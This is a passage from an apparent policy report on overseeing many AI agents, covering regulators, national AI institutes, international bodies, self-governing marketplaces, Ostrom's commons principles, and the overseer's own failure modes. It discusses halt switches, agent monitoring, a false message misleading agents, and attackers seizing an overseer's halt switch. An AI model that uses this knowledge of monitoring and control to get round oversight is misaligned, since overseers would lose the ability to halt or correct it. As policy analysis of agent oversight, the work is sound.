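An overseer can direct agents only if it has legal power over somebody who can control them. A regulator can order a bank to limit its agents' trading or tell a marketplace to slow all orders. It has no such power over a stranger's agent on the open internet, but it might have power over the company that supplies the agent's model. That company could slow its service to every customer at once, including hospitals, so a law would have to say when the company may do this and who pays for the damage.

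Keeping backup ready requires checking that firms' plans work together. If 30 firms named the same fallback provider but it had room for only 15, an overseer that collected the plans could find the shortfall by counting. It could then ask some firms to choose another fallback or pay for reserved capacity.

Within one firm, a good design can make the switch unnecessary. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* describes how Form3, a payments company on Britain's list, runs its services on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails. This protects against a cloud outage but not against a mistake in Form3's own software, which would run on all the clouds.

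### Four kinds of overseer

These tasks need not belong to one organisation. Each of the likely candidates already does some of them.

| Overseer | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator for one sector | Licences, inspectors and confidential data | Suppliers and agents that work across sectors |
| National AI body | Skill in testing models used in any sector | Often lacks power to give orders or a guaranteed right to test foreign models |
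| International body | Standards and information that cover many countries | Cannot enforce its standards |
| Self-governing group | Detailed knowledge, and rules that it can change quickly | Outsiders, and members who gain by breaking the rules |

A financial regulator can act soonest because it already licenses financial firms and collects their records. The FCA told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that it was not asking for new powers over AI and would use its existing ones in full, working with the regulators of competition, communications and data protection. Those powers may be enough for trading agents. But a model that fails will disrupt hauliers and hospitals as well as banks, and a financial regulator has little reason to prepare for disruption outside finance.

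A national AI body can test a model on behalf of every sector, but it needs access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, evaluates powerful models before their release. In September 2026 the US administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the British government regained access the following month, but its AI minister acknowledged that a country relying on another's technology could not be sure an agreement would last.

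A legal right to inspect would make such a body less dependent on goodwill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the British government proposed a clause in October that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Parliament would have to pass the clause first, and a British court might struggle to enforce it against a company with no staff or property in Britain.

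An international body could oversee model providers across the many countries where they have customers. But governments would have to give it powers, and the United States, which hosts the most AI companies, is unwilling. Business Standard reports that President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". For now, it would be more realistic for the body to share incident reports and publish standards, as the Financial Stability Board (FSB) does.

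Self-governing groups can start without a treaty or a law. A freight marketplace could limit bookings per minute, require each seller to disclose which model its agent uses, and suspend members that break the rules. The FCA plans to work with industry, AI laboratories and other regulators on a framework for agents in finance that covers identity, delegated authority and accountability. Self-governing groups work best when their members lose more from a shared failure than they save by skimping on safeguards.

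In finance, the most practical arrangement is probably to split oversight among three bodies. The sector's regulator would collect reports and give orders, a national AI body would run the joint tests, and an international AI body would compare results for providers that operate worldwide. No country has tried this for AI agents, so the case for it rests on the powers and skills these bodies already have.

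### Who can act, and where nobody can

Reid and colleagues identify who is in a position to act on each risk in their Australian report. Even on the open internet, firms can voluntarily adopt shared standards and build the infrastructure to support them. Some gaps remain that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. Reid and colleagues describe these gaps for governments but make no policy recommendations.

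The port example shows how quickly such gaps appear:

| What goes wrong | Who could act alone | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One agent misreads a notice | Its owner, by checking bookings against the port's list | Little |
| All five agents misread it | The port, by rewriting the notice, or the provider, by correcting the model | Nobody has a duty to compare bookings across importers |
| All five call the same hauliers | The operator, if they book through one marketplace | Nobody can slow every agent on the open internet |
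| A false "terminal open" message spreads | Each firm, by checking what its own agents read | Nobody can withdraw the message everywhere |
| The shared provider goes down | Each importer, by using its fallback | Nobody makes sure that other providers can carry the extra load |

Some gaps are easier to close than others. The port or a trade association could start comparing bookings now if the importers agreed to share them. Slowing every agent on the internet would require the cooperation of many providers and governments, and would still miss agents that run on their owners' machines. An overseer should therefore start with the gaps that only need somebody to take responsibility for them.

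Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that no single actor can make agents reliable, secure and trustworthy, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. They add that only coalitions of companies or countries can address many of AI's risks to society. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, including staff of leading AI developers, government institutes and universities.

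Bengio and colleagues' research priorities include monitoring groups of agents after deployment, sharing reports of serious cyber incidents involving AI, and building ways to identify agents and trace their actions. No single party can do this alone. For example, a bank can issue credentials to its own agents, but those credentials are useless in a marketplace that does not recognise them, and a false identity is easy to create if anyone can issue one.

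A companion report lists ten principles for managing agents, including multi-agent stability and the ability to interrupt an agent. It says that practices for managing systems of many agents are still being researched. The consensus is good evidence that experts across competing companies and countries see the same problem, but it states research priorities and does not settle which body should have which powers.

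### What fisheries and irrigation suggest

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had themselves managed shared resources such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals for generations. She compared them with communities that had failed to do so. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin a shared resource unless the state controlled it or private owners divided it up.

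She found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to have. They had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, and a way for most users to help change those rules. They also had monitoring, penalties that started small and grew with repeated or serious offences, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Outside authorities respected the users' right to organise, and large systems consisted of smaller groups nested inside bigger ones.

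Agent populations also share resources that one user can deplete for others, such as places at a terminal, spare computing capacity and the willingness of buyers to trade in a falling market. Diversity is less obviously such a resource, but one firm's choice of model can reduce it for the others. If ten firms are split evenly between two models, one model's failure stops five of them. Each firm that then moves to the more popular model gets a better product, but it also adds one to the number of firms that can fail together.

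With clear boundaries, everyone knows who may use the resource and who must obey the rules. A marketplace can set these boundaries by registering every agent under a legal owner. This is harder when agents arrive unannounced, such as when a customer sends one to a service built for people. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, and that firms will need to establish which agent started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. These restrictions create a boundary, but a bank could also use them to keep competitors' products away from its customers.

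Monitoring worked in Ostrom's irrigation systems partly because it took little effort. Where farmers took water in turn, the next in line was waiting and would notice if the current user took too long. Agents leave detailed records, so a marketplace can monitor their bookings just as easily. But a haulier cannot see which model a competitor's agent runs on, and the competitor has reasons to keep it secret. It is therefore easier to monitor what agents do than what they have in common. Kohli proposes methods that combine firms' totals without revealing any one firm's total. These would help detect synchronised trading, but not a shared blind spot that has yet to cause an error.

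Graduated sanctions work less well on AI agents unless they are adapted. A farmer who takes too much water gets a small fine the first time and a larger penalty the next. The small fine corrects an honest mistake without driving the farmer out. Reid and colleagues note that agents' identities are short-lived, so threats such as dismissal or legal liability don't deter the agents themselves. If each new agent is entitled to one warning, an owner with 1,000 agents can break a rule 1,000 times before paying anything, so penalties have to escalate by owner rather than by agent.

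Speed is another problem, because the farmer has time to change between offences, while 1,000 copies of an agent can all commit their first offence within a minute. A marketplace could slow the whole group immediately and decide later whether to fine the owner. Correlated failure is harder still, because a firm that chose the most popular model has broken no rule. Ethereum's penalty suits that case better, since it rises with the number of validators that fail together instead of with one operator's past offences.

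Ostrom's cases are encouraging, but they involved at most about 15,000 people, who depended heavily on the resource and could expect to deal with one another for years. A marketplace with regular members may resemble these cases, but the open internet does not, and nobody has shown that Ostrom's principles would work there.

### Could the overseer become the weak point?

A central overseer could fail in a way that affects every agent. Attackers could take over its halt switch or use its dependency map to choose which supplier to attack. The overseer could also make an honest mistake that affects the whole system, as Germany's rule-makers did when they required solar panels to switch off at the same grid frequency.

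Sharing the decision reduces this danger. Suppose a single overseer has a 1 per cent chance of ordering a needless halt in any year and a 10 per cent chance of missing a real emergency. If three overseers decide independently and any two can order a halt, the chance of a needless halt falls to about 0.03 per cent and the chance of missing an emergency to 2.8 per cent. These figures assume that the three use different data and methods, and such diversity matters as much for overseers as for the agents they watch.

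Centralising information more than control also helps. One body can keep the map while marketplaces and firms hold their own halt switches, with limits that still work if the central body is offline. Ostrom's nested groups have this structure. But local operators may hesitate to halt their own profitable business, so the central body still needs some power to overrule them.

Critics also worry about capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The risk is high for AI because a few providers hold most of the technical knowledge, and an institute that tests their models by invitation has a reason not to offend them. Large companies may also welcome a costly safety rule if it keeps smaller competitors out, which would leave the population of agents less diverse.

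Published findings, limits on staff moving straight to the companies and a legal right to information would all reduce the risk of companies influencing their overseer. Dividing the powers also helps. In Britain, the Treasury designates suppliers and the regulators supervise them, so a company would have to influence more than one body. An overseer still needs expertise, and avoiding everyone with industry experience might leave it independent but unable to understand what it saw.

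Good evidence supports the objection that an overseer would be too slow. Britain's law on critical suppliers dates from 2023, but the first designations took effect only in July 2026. In April 2026, the chair of the Treasury Committee complained that the powers were "sitting unused" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). The FSB moved faster, turning its draft into final practices in about four months, but those practices are not binding.

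Slow decisions matter less if software applies the limits automatically once the overseer has set them. Keeping the register of which firms use which models up to date is harder. If 2 per cent of firms changed their main model each month, a register that was accurate in January would be wrong about more than a fifth of them a year later. Quarterly updates would cut that to about 6 per cent, and model providers could supply the changes automatically from their customer records if the law required it.
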